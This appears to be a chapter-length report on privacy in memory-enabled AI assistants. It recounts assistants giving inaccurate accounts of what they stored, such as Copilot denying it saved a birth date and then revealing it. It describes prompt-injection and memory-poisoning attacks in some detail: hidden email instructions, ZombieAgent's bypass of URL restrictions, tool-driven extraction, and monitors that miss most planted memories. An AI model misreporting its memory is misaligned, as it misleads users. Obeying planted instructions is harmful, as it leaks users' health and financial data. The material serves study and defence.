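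The startup Scatter Lab built Lee Luda, a South Korean companion chatbot, from conversations that people had submitted to its dating advice service. Kim (2021), in *The Korea Times*, reports that the chatbot began giving out those people's names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers. According to the AI Incident Database, the company had failed to delete or encode names, phone numbers and addresses before using the conversations in development. The chatbot chose its replies from about 100 million sentences written by real women in their twenties, so it could repeat a stranger's message without having memorised it in its weights, and users could read that message without needing token probabilities.

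The South Korean privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in April 2021 for eight violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered the company to pay people up to 400,000 won each. Hogan Lovells' *South Korea* reports that the court found the company had used the chats of roughly 600,000 people without meaningful consent, and that it rejected the company's argument that their identities were sufficiently disguised. The judgment is under appeal.

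## Attacks on saved memories while the assistant is running

Saved memories can leak even if the model's weights haven't memorised them, as did the stored sentences that Lee Luda repeated. The system usually pastes saved memories into the model's input as ordinary text, so anyone who can steer the model for a single reply may be able to access them.

### From an incoming email to an outgoing message

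The model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the retrieved memories, the recent conversation and any email or web page the assistant has just read. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give priority to the developer and the user. But the marks are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat an email purely as information rather than as instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI considers some attacks that exploit this in AI browsers likely to persist.

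Suppose Ines has connected her assistant to her email and asks it to find the wedding invitation. One of the messages it reads is from a stranger and contains instructions for the assistant, perhaps in white text on a white background, to look up information about the user's health and pass on what it finds. If the model complies, the system searches her saved memories and adds the line about her relapse to the model's input. The model then sends that line out of the system, for example in an email or a request to a web page that the stranger controls, while Ines sees only an answer about the wedding.

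Each of these steps is part of the assistant's normal work, so the developer cannot simply forbid them. One defence is to limit outgoing connections. In earlier attacks on ChatGPT, the model added private data to the end of a web address, which the site's owner could then read. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from altering the addresses it was given. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a way around this rule. The researchers supplied many finished addresses, and ChatGPT revealed the data through which ones it opened and in what order. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's device could not have blocked them. A stricter rule would allow connections only to approved sites, but the assistant could then no longer browse freely.

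Another defence is to show the user each outgoing message and wait for approval. This works well for an email if the user reads it, but less well for a web address, which may look meaningless, or for an assistant that checks the inbox while the user is asleep.

Developers can also track where text came from. The system labels the stranger's email as untrusted, keeps the label on anything copied from it, and refuses to send private data to an address that carries the label. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so persuasive wording in an email cannot override it. Tracking is harder when the model rewrites text. If it summarises Ines's words and the stranger's together, the system must either label the whole summary untrusted or lose track of the source. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory system with a confirmation interface and a test of the sending step. The test tries to pass an address from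 an untrusted email directly to the email tool, so it can find a weak barrier even if the model never tries to leak data.

### Two attacks called SPORE

In 2026 two research groups used the name SPORE for different attacks. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026), from April, describes an attack that works by questioning the model. The researchers call their target "agent memory", but they put the private text directly in the model's context, with no separate store to search. They assumed the attacker could send prompts to the same conversation.

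The 560 test cases covered seven kinds of data, including social security numbers, phone numbers and addresses. Because models often refuse to repeat such details, the attacker presents the data as harmless and asks for a slightly altered copy, then undoes the alteration, with up to 20 guesses. The attack succeeded on the first attempt in 70.4% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, 69.5% with GPT-5.4 and 22.0% with Qwen3.5. Within five attempts, the figures rose to 80.2%, 93.9% and 49.1%. If the attacker could also see the ten most probable tokens at each step, they did not need to guess repeatedly, and the first attempt worked on GPT-5.4 in 73.4% of cases.

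Cui and colleagues tested a safety model that screens incoming prompts. It rated the risk of two older attacks at about 94% and of their own at 11%. A defence called IGNORE cut their attack's first-attempt success on Qwen3.6-Plus from 35.0% to 3.2%, but on GPT-5.4 only from 69.5% to 66.3%. The researchers consider filtering the model's output a workable alternative, though the filter would have to detect altered copies as well as exact ones.

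A stranger with a separate account could not use the April attack directly on Ines, because her memories would not be in the stranger's conversation. The attack is more relevant when several people share an assistant, or when the request is hidden in an email. Like COVA, it targets short, formatted details rather than confessions.

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that works through a tool, an outside service that the assistant calls, such as a weather lookup. A dishonest developer offers a useful tool and later changes what it sends back.

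Many services tie each memory to one user's account so that nobody else can search it. This does not prevent the July attack, because it does not restrict where the search results go. Ines's own assistant searches her memories, as it is allowed to, and then includes the results in its next request to the tool.

The attack depends on a common design in which the system uses the tool's latest reply as a search query, which lets the tool influence which memories the system retrieves. Gao and colleagues put a command only in the tool's first reply, and it stays in the current conversation. Later replies contain only topics, such as "diabetes". Repeating the command in every reply would make the replies' embeddings more alike, and the search would keep returning the same records.

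To find new records, the attacker groups the embeddings of those already stolen and scores each possible keyword a by its distance from the nearest group:

score(a) = min over c of (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between a and the group's centre c.

The highest-scoring keyword is the one least similar to anything already found. If four rounds in a row find nothing new, the attacker switches to searching around the edges of known groups, and later switches back.

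Agent platforms typically limit an assistant to 5 to 20 tool calls per request. Before the assistant reaches this limit, the tool can leave an instruction that restarts the theft during a later message. The table shows the results for an assistant using GPT-5-mini with 200 stored records from medical consultations. Each search returned three records.

| How often the user's requests called the tool | Records extracted |
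|---|---|
| 200 times | 80.0% |
| 20 times, with unrelated messages after each | 47.0% |
| Once, with unrelated messages afterwards | 14.0% |
| Once, with the restart instruction saved in long-term memory and 200 later messages | 76.5% |

The last result is the most worrying because one call to the tool was enough to start a theft that continued in new conversations. However, the later messages resembled the topic under which the assistant had saved the instruction, and the figure fell to 42.0% with less similar messages.

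With 200 calls, the attack extracted 75.5% of records from an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% from one running on DeepSeek's chat model. A memory design that screens and summarises what it retrieves lowered the GPT-5-mini figure to 55.0%. On two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, extraction rates ranged from 29.5% to 67.5%. The attack sometimes disrupted the assistant enough for a user to notice. In the basic test with GPT-5-mini, only 61.5% of the user's requests received a proper answer, so Ines might well have thought the app was broken.

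Gao and colleagues tried two defences against the version of the attack that had extracted 80.0% of the records. When a second model removed suspicious instructions from the tool's replies, the attack extracted 54.0%. When the developer's instructions prohibited sending private data, it extracted 32.5%, or 65 records. The researchers recommend limiting each tool to the kinds of memory it needs, and enforcing that limit outside the model. A weather service would then receive the user's town but nothing about their drinking. The researchers did not measure how well this defence works, and it would offer less protection from a dishonest medical booking service, which has a legitimate reason to see health information.

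### What an assistant's choices give away

Some assistants condense a user's history into a short profile to personalise their answers, which makes the original wording harder to steal. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which summarising the key facts cut the extraction of planted random strings by 64% to 76%. But the paper also shows that an outsider can work out facts in a hidden profile by watching what the assistant chooses.

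The attacker in their September study is someone the assistant deals with on the user's behalf. Suppose a hotel asks Ines's assistant to choose a welcome gift, and the assistant doesn't pick the wine. That alone proves little, so the hotel then asks it to choose a dinner menu and stock the minibar, without mentioning alcohol. If the assistant avoids alcohol each time, the hotel has better evidence that Ines's profile contains a reason to avoid it. If the assistant orders wine, the profile probably contains no such reason.

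Li and colleagues automated this process in an attack called UMPeek. It lists possible explanations for a choice and picks the next ordinary request that best distinguishes between them. It accepts a claim only if the assistant's behaviour supports it and nothing contradicts it. The hotel would still not know about Ines's relapse, because pregnancy, religion or medication could explain the same choices.

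The researchers measured success with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the attacker's claims that are correct and R is the share of the profile's facts that the attacker recovers. Across four collections of test tasks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619 with up to 16 follow-up requests, compared with 0.100 for the best existing attack. Much of the gain came from choosing good questions. On a smaller, balanced set of cases, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about the same number of questions scored 0.281.

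UMPeek also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With only three requests, precision and recall both averaged 0.50, so about half of its claims were wrong and it missed about half of the facts tested. The histories were synthetic, and the researchers tested only facts that they knew the services had kept. Their examples are mild, such as an interest in travel photography. An assistant may reveal a diagnosis less readily than such an interest, or more clearly if the diagnosis affects many decisions.

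With two defences that judged each reply separately, attackers still recovered about 65% and 90% as much after 16 follow-ups as they did with no defence. Another defence compared each choice with the one the assistant would have made without the profile, and withheld choices once the differences together revealed too much. It reduced the attack's average F1 to 0.187, compared with about 0.32 and 0.44 for the other two. But it made the assistant less useful, because a choice that reveals something about Ines to the hotel can also spare her a bottle of wine. On one set of tasks, the assistant scored 0.48 with this defence, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 with the others.

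A developer could instead keep the most sensitive facts out of the profile used for such errands. Li and colleagues mention SP-Mem, a design that stores sensitive values separately from a sanitised memory. This would help in the hotel example only if the sanitised memory also left out the preference for alcohol-free options.

### Turning a stolen index back into text

A thief who takes only the embedding index, which stores memories as lists of numbers, may still be able to recover the text. Early inversion methods recovered some of the words. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that recovered far more. It guessed a passage, compared the guess's embedding with the original, and corrected the guess, repeating this several times. The program recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, as well as full names from clinical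 notes.

Saved memories are often short enough for this kind of attack. Ines's "Relapsed in March after six years. Husband unaware." is well under 32 tokens. Longer passages are harder to recover word for word, but an approximate version of a confession can be just as harmful.

The 2023 method required access to the model that had produced the embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues showed how to translate embeddings from an unknown model into the format of a known one, without any matching pairs of texts. An attacker could then infer sensitive facts about the original documents from the translated embeddings. A company therefore cannot rely on keeping its embedding model secret. Gao and colleagues' attack also extracted 78% to 80% of the records with each of three embedding models on the attacker's side, though it used embeddings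 only to choose topics.

Companies should protect an index as carefully as the text it came from, and delete both together. Adding random noise to the numbers can make inversion harder, but too much noise makes search less accurate.

### Memories that a stranger writes

An attacker who can make an assistant save a memory may influence it long after the original email or web page is gone. Researchers call this memory poisoning. TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* reports an early case, in which Johann Rehberger planted a memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app send both sides of later conversations to his server. OpenAI partly fixed the problem.

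In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company Tenable had found seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT that could expose users' memories and chat histories. OpenAI had addressed some of them. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes an attack that starts in the comment section of a blog or news site. Although ChatGPT reads web pages with a second model that cannot see the user's memories, Tenable's researchers used text on a page to plant memories that could later leak the user's other memories. The flaw was still unpatched when Tenable published its advisory.

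Radware's attack on ChatGPT also left a lasting memory. OpenAI had tried to keep memories apart from connected services such as Gmail. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after using a connected service there, and it could not open an attacker's links directly from memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memories first and then use a connected service. The researchers shared a file that made ChatGPT save two rules, which remained in effect in new chats. The first was to read a certain email and follow its instructions whenever the user wrote anything. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The researchers also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

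Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, nearly 12 weeks later. Radware does not explain what OpenAI changed. Radware sells protection for AI agents, but Bugcrowd, which handled the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack.

A planted memory can also stay inactive until it is most useful to the attacker. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes an attack in which an email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory. When the user later discusses health, money or legal trouble, the assistant sends the user's personal information to the attacker. Ines could receive the email in January and see nothing unusual until after she wrote about her drinking in March.

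Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured how often a single email could plant a false memory without the user noticing. They trained a model to write the emails by testing them on a simulated personal assistant they had built. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant saved the memory, said nothing about it and later acted on it. When OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, checked email in the background, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Simple handwritten instructions to save something silently never worked on either model.

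Existing defences did poorly. A detector that inspected incoming emails missed 91.6% of the attacks, and a monitor that reviewed everything the assistant did missed 93.5% on OpenClaw and 40.4% on Claude's system. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text still saved the false memory in 49.1% of cases.

Having the user ask the assistant to state what it had checked and done was much simpler and worked better. The attack's complete success rate on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. But OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the report and delete the memory. Asking also doesn't help when the assistant checks email in the background, unless the developer builds in a similar report.

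High success rates can depend on favorable test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier attack with reported injection rates above 95%. In *MemoryDojo* (November 2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how an assistant's existing memories affect an attack. They inserted one malicious passage into something the assistant read, then tracked it through later office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in five memory systems. The table compares assistants that started with an empty memory to assistants that had already stored about 50 harmless conversations.

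| Memory system | Later tasks affected, empty memory | Later tasks affected, after 50 conversations | Test runs affected at least once, after 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The assistants with a history also had to switch between different kinds of task, which accounts for part of the drop. Still, in every system, the attack affected more tasks when assistants had the same mixture of tasks without the 50 conversations. A long history seems to protect users somewhat, because the system has more text other than the planted text to find when it searches. This protection is limited, since one successful theft may be enough, and the attack succeeded at least once in 45.2% of the runs with Memora.

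The way a system retrieves memories matters as much as what it stores. Graphiti saved the malicious passage in every run that began with an empty memory, but retrieved it for only 30.6% of later tasks. In one case the researchers examined, Graphiti had stored the passage word for word, but its search returned only short facts about how people and things were related, which did not include the passage.

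Developers can add checks before the assistant saves text, when it retrieves it or before it acts on it. *MemPoison* (2026) found that no single type of defence covered all three stages. Checks before saving mainly caught openly malicious text. They were less effective when two harmless-looking memories became dangerous together, or when a memory took effect only after a particular trigger. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found that existing defences against prompt injection gave incomplete coverage.

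A user who deletes the original malicious entry may leave copies of its instruction behind. In all five systems that Yang and colleagues tested, the instruction sometimes spread to new memories, for instance when the assistant followed it and then saved a record of what it had done.

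## What assistants keep, show and fail to delete

Most assistants with memory have a settings page that lists what they have saved about the user, with a button to delete it. *FORGETMENOT*, an audit by Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, tested how complete that page is and how well deletion works in ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and the companion app Replika.

The researchers invented two people and gave each of them 83 attributes, including a blood type, a home address, a criminal record and a drinking habit. They chose unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 conversations through free accounts, using a program that typed into the products' websites. Some of these conversations told the assistant the attributes. In the basic version, the invented person mentioned them while asking for ordinary help, such as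 drafting an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

The remaining conversations tested what the assistant had kept. The researchers ran them with nothing deleted, with only the chat log deleted, and with both the chat log and the saved memories deleted. They asked what the assistant remembered about the user, then asked about each attribute separately. They also used indirect prompts, such as a task that required the attribute, or an urgent request to complete a sentence like "my blood type is".

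The first four columns of figures in the table show shares of the 83 attributes, measured after the researchers deleted the chat log but kept the saved memories. An attribute counts as stored if it appeared on the memory page or in a reply to a direct question. The last column shows the share of answers that still contained the right value 48 hours after full deletion. Replika's two storage figures are calculated from the averages for all five assistants.

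| Assistant | Stored without a request | Shown on the memory page | Revealed by specific questions | Stored after pasted text with "remember" | Answers leaking after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 71.1% | 84.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 48.2% | 47.0% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 34.9% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 30.1% | 44.6% | 3.7% |
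| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 47.0% | 2.1% |

ChatGPT stored 91% of the health attributes and all those about money, life events and harmful habits. Claude stored the fewest attributes overall but still stored every financial one, so an assistant that stores less can still store sensitive information.

### What the memory page leaves out

On average, specific questions revealed about 21 percentage points more than the memory page showed. Part of that gap comes from Gemini and Copilot, whose memory pages showed nothing in this test. For the other three assistants, the gap averaged about 14 points, mostly because of ChatGPT.

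Asking the assistant for a summary was a poor substitute for the page. Asking "What do you remember about me?" revealed 19 points less than asking specific questions, and Claude's answers to it covered only 6.0% of the attributes. Direct denials were also unreliable. In one example, Copilot said it had not stored the user's date of birth, then gave the date in response to an indirect prompt.

The gap could arise even if companies keep no secret file. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings, one for saved memories and another that lets ChatGPT draw on past chats. A fact from a past chat can affect an answer without being added to a list. According to AI Toolbox, a software vendor, OpenAI also states that the summary shown to users may omit details the memory feature can use. The researchers deleted the chats before comparing the page with the answers, but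 some information from those chats may have remained in the system.

The difference hardly matters to Ines. If the page doesn't list her relapse, she has no entry to delete and no reason to look for one.

### What real accounts contain

In the real ChatGPT accounts that Dash and colleagues studied, users had not asked for most of the saved memories either. OpenAI said in its documentation that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user explicitly asked. Yet 7% of the memories contained data that European law gives extra protection, such as health, religion or sexuality, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few phrased differently.

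A language model judged that 77% of the memories stated or paraphrased the user's words and another 14% followed logically from them, leaving 9% with weak support or none. Some of those may have come from uploaded files that the judging model could not see. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. The same kind of inference could turn Ines's question about Clara's medication into a memory that Ines takes it.

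*What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a larger analysis by Garimella, covers 12,112 memories from 766 users. Only 0.6% of the memories showed signs that the user had asked ChatGPT to save them. About 65% were mundane, such as a preference for short answers. Others listed drugs with their doses, and one contained a working username and password for a database. More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified other people, including children, former partners and colleagues. Garimella describes the work as a first pass and says the labels, which GPT-5 assigned, still need checking, so the percentages are less reliable than the examples.

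### Pasted text that contains "remember"

Suppose Ines asks an assistant to tidy a note to herself that begins "Remember to tell the doctor about the relapse." The assistant may mistake "Remember" for a request to save what follows. Unlike the memory poisoning described earlier, this involves no attacker.

Jarin and colleagues simulated this accident by pasting in emails and documents that contained both the invented person's details and phrases such as "remember", then asking for a summary or a rewrite in the next message. Copilot's storage rose by 25 points, Claude's by 16 and Gemini's by 11. Claude had stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers, in the basic version but stored half of them in this one. Gemini went from storing none of the attributes about painful events, such as a divorce or a bereavement, to storing all of them. Replika's storage fell by 12 points.

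The word "remember" may not explain the whole increase, because the pasted text also presented the facts together and these conversations lasted four or five turns instead of ten to fourteen. The same text without the trigger phrases would have been a better comparison.

Users could not rely on the assistants' acknowledgments to know what was being saved. Claude acknowledged saving 21.2% of the pasted facts, but the researchers later found 47.0% of the attributes in its memory. Gemini acknowledged saving 82.3% of the facts, but the researchers found 44.6% of the attributes. They calculated the two measures differently, but the gaps are large and in opposite directions.

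### What remains after deletion

After the researchers deleted the chat log, deleting the saved memories too made a large difference to how often some assistants answered specific questions correctly, and almost none for others. The table shows the rates before and after this second deletion.

| Assistant | Facts mentioned in conversation | Facts in pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% → 26.7% | 45.5% → 28.3% |
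| Copilot | 24.8% → 23.8% | 33.3% → 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% → 0.6% | 19.4% → 5.0% |

The same Copilot deletion controls removed almost everything in one set of accounts and almost nothing in the other, which suggests that some deletions had failed or were still in progress.

Putting the same questions to blank accounts that had never received the facts could have ruled out guessing, but *FORGETMENOT* describes no such accounts and relies on unusual values instead. This works well for some facts. After deletion, ChatGPT still revealed that one invented user had ulcerative colitis and had obtained a particular work visa, and a model is very unlikely to guess either. Alcohol use, which Replika got right in about 92% of its answers after the pasted-text test, is easier to guess because there are only a few plausible answers. A question about someone's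 divorce also gives away most of the answer.

GPT-4.1 graded the answers and matched human judgements on 99% of a 500-answer sample. A 1% error rate could account for all of Claude's 0.6% result, but for very little of ChatGPT's much higher one. So although the paper reports that all five assistants leaked, the evidence of leftover data is much stronger for ChatGPT than for Claude.

The 48-hour wait also limits what the test can show. The researchers chose it because companies acknowledge that deletions take time to spread through their systems. But according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, while OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep chats longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated them from the account. Ashley Madison's paid deletion also had a delay,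 though a much longer one. Repeating the questions after a month would show whether ChatGPT was slow to delete the facts or had kept them.

Confusing controls may cause some of the leakage. To remove a fact completely, OpenAI tells users to delete it from the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, and files, and to disconnect any app that contains it. The researchers deleted all chats and all saved memories. If the summary already existed separately in June, they may have missed it, as an ordinary user could. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the option "Delete and turn off memory" leaves past chats in place, and that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns the feature back on.

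Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable during the audit, so the researchers deleted its activity history instead. The paper gives the deletion steps for the other four assistants but not for Replika, which makes Replika's high figure harder to interpret.

The study also used only two invented people, and paid accounts may behave differently. Replika was the only companion app included, so the results cannot be generalized to Nomi or Character.AI. The paper reports no response from any of the five companies.

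### Facts that turn up in emails

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether Gemini would email stored facts to someone else. They counted a leak only when the email contained a fact that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation, so it had to come from memory. Gemini leaked the fact in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) leaked at least once. Only 10% of identifiers leaked. The leaked facts included a home address, a user's immigration status, an emergency procedure after a miscarriage, and heavy drinking with blackouts.

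The researchers used prompts like those an attacker or a careless user might supply. Their figure shows that such prompts can get private facts out of Gemini, but it does not measure how often an everyday email would contain such facts. They could not run the test on the other four assistants, which did not send emails on their own at the time.

### The right fact in the wrong setting

Whether an email leaks something depends on who receives it. A courier needs Ines's address, and her doctor needs to know about her drinking. Under Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is assessed by the norms of its setting, not by whether the facts are public or private. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), the theory bases appropriateness on people's roles, the purpose and the governing norms. Ines's doctor may tell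 a liver specialist about her relapse, but not her employer. An assistant with one memory for everything can easily break these norms, because it brings facts from the conversation where Ines shared them into every other task.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test called *CIMemories*. They created ten synthetic users with about 147 attributes each and had models write messages for some 45 tasks per user, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 labelled which facts each recipient needed, playing three people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The researchers scored only the facts all three agreed on.

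The errors included telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and giving a human resources department the case number of a divorce. GPT-5 usually picked the right subject but not the right details. For example, a financial aid office received most of the financial facts it needed, but also some it didn't need.

Small risks add up with use. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact each time it writes a message, the probability that it does so at least once in n messages is

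1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each message independently has a 5% chance of revealing something inappropriately, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five messages will do so. In one experiment, GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of a user's attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote the message for each task five times, the figure reached 25.1%. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the violations, but the model then also left out facts that recipients needed.

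Newer models are much less likely to state a secret outright, but they still reveal it indirectly. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a memory that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or debt. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, meals and travel. The researchers scored only tasks that the model could complete without that fact. A separate model read each reply and guessed what was private about the sender.

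To remove lucky guesses, they repeated the test with the sensitive records taken out of memory and subtracted the results:

inferred leakage = (cases guessed with the records) − (cases guessed without them).

The audit of commercial assistants lacked this kind of control. The table shows results under ordinary instructions before the arrow and under instructions not to overshare after it. A case counts as a leak if any of five replies reveals the fact.

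| Model | Reply names the fact | Reader's first guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 35.8% → 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 23.5% → 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 16.6% → 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 53.7% → 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 59.7% → 33.4% |

The models revealed facts about users in replies meant to help them. For a user with diabetes, a reply might ask the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. Asking only whether the room has a fridge would meet the same need more discreetly. Nobody had tried to trick the model, whereas in the UMPeek attack the outsider chose questions to expose the profile.

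Neither more computation before answering nor removing the condition's name from the stored records did much to reduce these hints. A model instructed to look for secrets can work out what a busy hotel clerk might not notice, and recipients increasingly use their own models to read their messages.

Huang and colleagues suggest withholding irrelevant memories before the assistant starts writing. *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark with 729 communication tasks, provides some evidence that this helps. Assistants disclosed 1.2% of the off-limits details without memory and 35% to 53% with it, depending on the system. For one system, a rule to recall a memory only when the task required it reduced disclosure from 35.3% to 16.7%. The share of replies that were helpful and leaked nothing rose from 30.9% to 46.0%. Even with the rule, almost a third of the tasks involved at least one leak.

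### Sharing an account

Ines's husband needs no special technique if they share an account, because an assistant usually cannot distinguish his questions from hers. *FORGETMENOT* warns that facts from one person's conversations may remain available to others on the account, even after deletion. The researchers did not test this with several people, but he could easily type the same plain questions they used. On Replika, asking what it remembered revealed 42.2% of the attributes.

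He might also find out by accident. *PersistBench* (2026) examines cases where assistants bring memories into unrelated conversations. If he asks for a beef stew recipe and the assistant replaces the red wine "since you're avoiding alcohol", he may wonder who "you" refers to.

Temporary chats offer less protection here than their name suggests. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, they stay out of the chat history but can still use existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off before the first message. Ines could use one to keep a new confession out of the history, but her husband could also use one to ask about her old confessions without leaving a record there for her to find.

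Separate accounts with separate passwords would prevent most of this, if neither partner stays logged in on a shared device. The phone may still hold copies of deleted conversations. Keverenge (2026), in *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted*, reports that researchers recovered them from AI apps that run on the phone itself, though this takes forensic access that few partners have.

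Jarin and colleagues recommend requiring a password or PIN before an assistant reveals sensitive memories. This would stop a husband who picks up an unlocked laptop from seeing them, but only if the assistant also left them out of ordinary answers, such as the stew recipe, until someone entered the password or PIN. It would do little against a partner who can pressure Ines into entering it.

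## When the company sells, uses or must hand over conversations

A password can keep Ines's husband out of her account, but it doesn't restrict the company that runs the service. The company can sell her conversations along with the business, use them for advertising or hand them to a court without anyone breaking into its servers.

### The Character.AI auction

Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In Chapter 11, a company deals with its debts under a court's supervision and may sell what it owns. According to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026), the app had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

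Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court they expected any buyer to meet nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). These include effective age checks, no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to, and advertising opt-outs that cover a whole account rather than one device. The standard sale contract the company filed three weeks later contained none of the nine, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

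Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder, or stalking horse, in the bankruptcy auction of its app and user data. The bidder's $10 million offer set the minimum price. The bidder had existed for one day, and its contract named no parent company or investors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the choice on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

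Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office and a privacy ombudsman then dropped their objections to the choice of bidder. Dropping those objections did not mean they endorsed the transfer of the chats.

By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and doctors. The attorneys general objected that the opening contract did not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data on request, and that the buyer could resell the data.

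The data links each chat to a profile and an IP address, and includes risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Safety monitoring can therefore add to what a buyer learns. If Character.AI had flagged Ines, the buyer could find her by her score without reading any of her messages.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's technology. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, so it had not approved either deal as of 6 December.

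The winning bid works out to about $1.50 per US account, a price that covers the brand, the apps and the AI models as well as the chat histories.

### How a privacy policy affects a bankruptcy sale

Section 363(b)(1) of the US Bankruptcy Code restricts some sales of personally identifiable information. A court applies it in steps:

1. It checks whether the company gave its customers a policy that prohibits transferring their personal information to outsiders.
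2. It checks whether that policy was in effect on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. If there was no such policy on that day, this restriction does not apply.
3. If there was, it asks whether the proposed sale is consistent with the policy. A sale that is consistent satisfies the restriction.
4. If the sale is inconsistent, the court can approve it only after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman. It must consider the circumstances of the sale and find that nobody has shown that it would break other laws.

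The ombudsman is an independent expert who investigates and advises but cannot block a sale. Step 4 also favours the seller somewhat, because an objector must show that the sale would be illegal.

The relevant Character.AI policy is the one in effect on 12 October, which the company had updated on 1 July. According to the Justice Department filing that Smalley describes, the company was already trying to sell its assets in July. The policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed the company to transfer their information if the business was sold. The Justice Department's office called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to put earlier versions on record, show whether they had mentioned such transfers, and explain how it had told users about the changes.

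If the earlier versions already allowed a transfer, the July update makes little difference. If the update introduced that permission, the company changed the rules a little over three months before it needed the permission, and people who had confided in the app for years may never have noticed.

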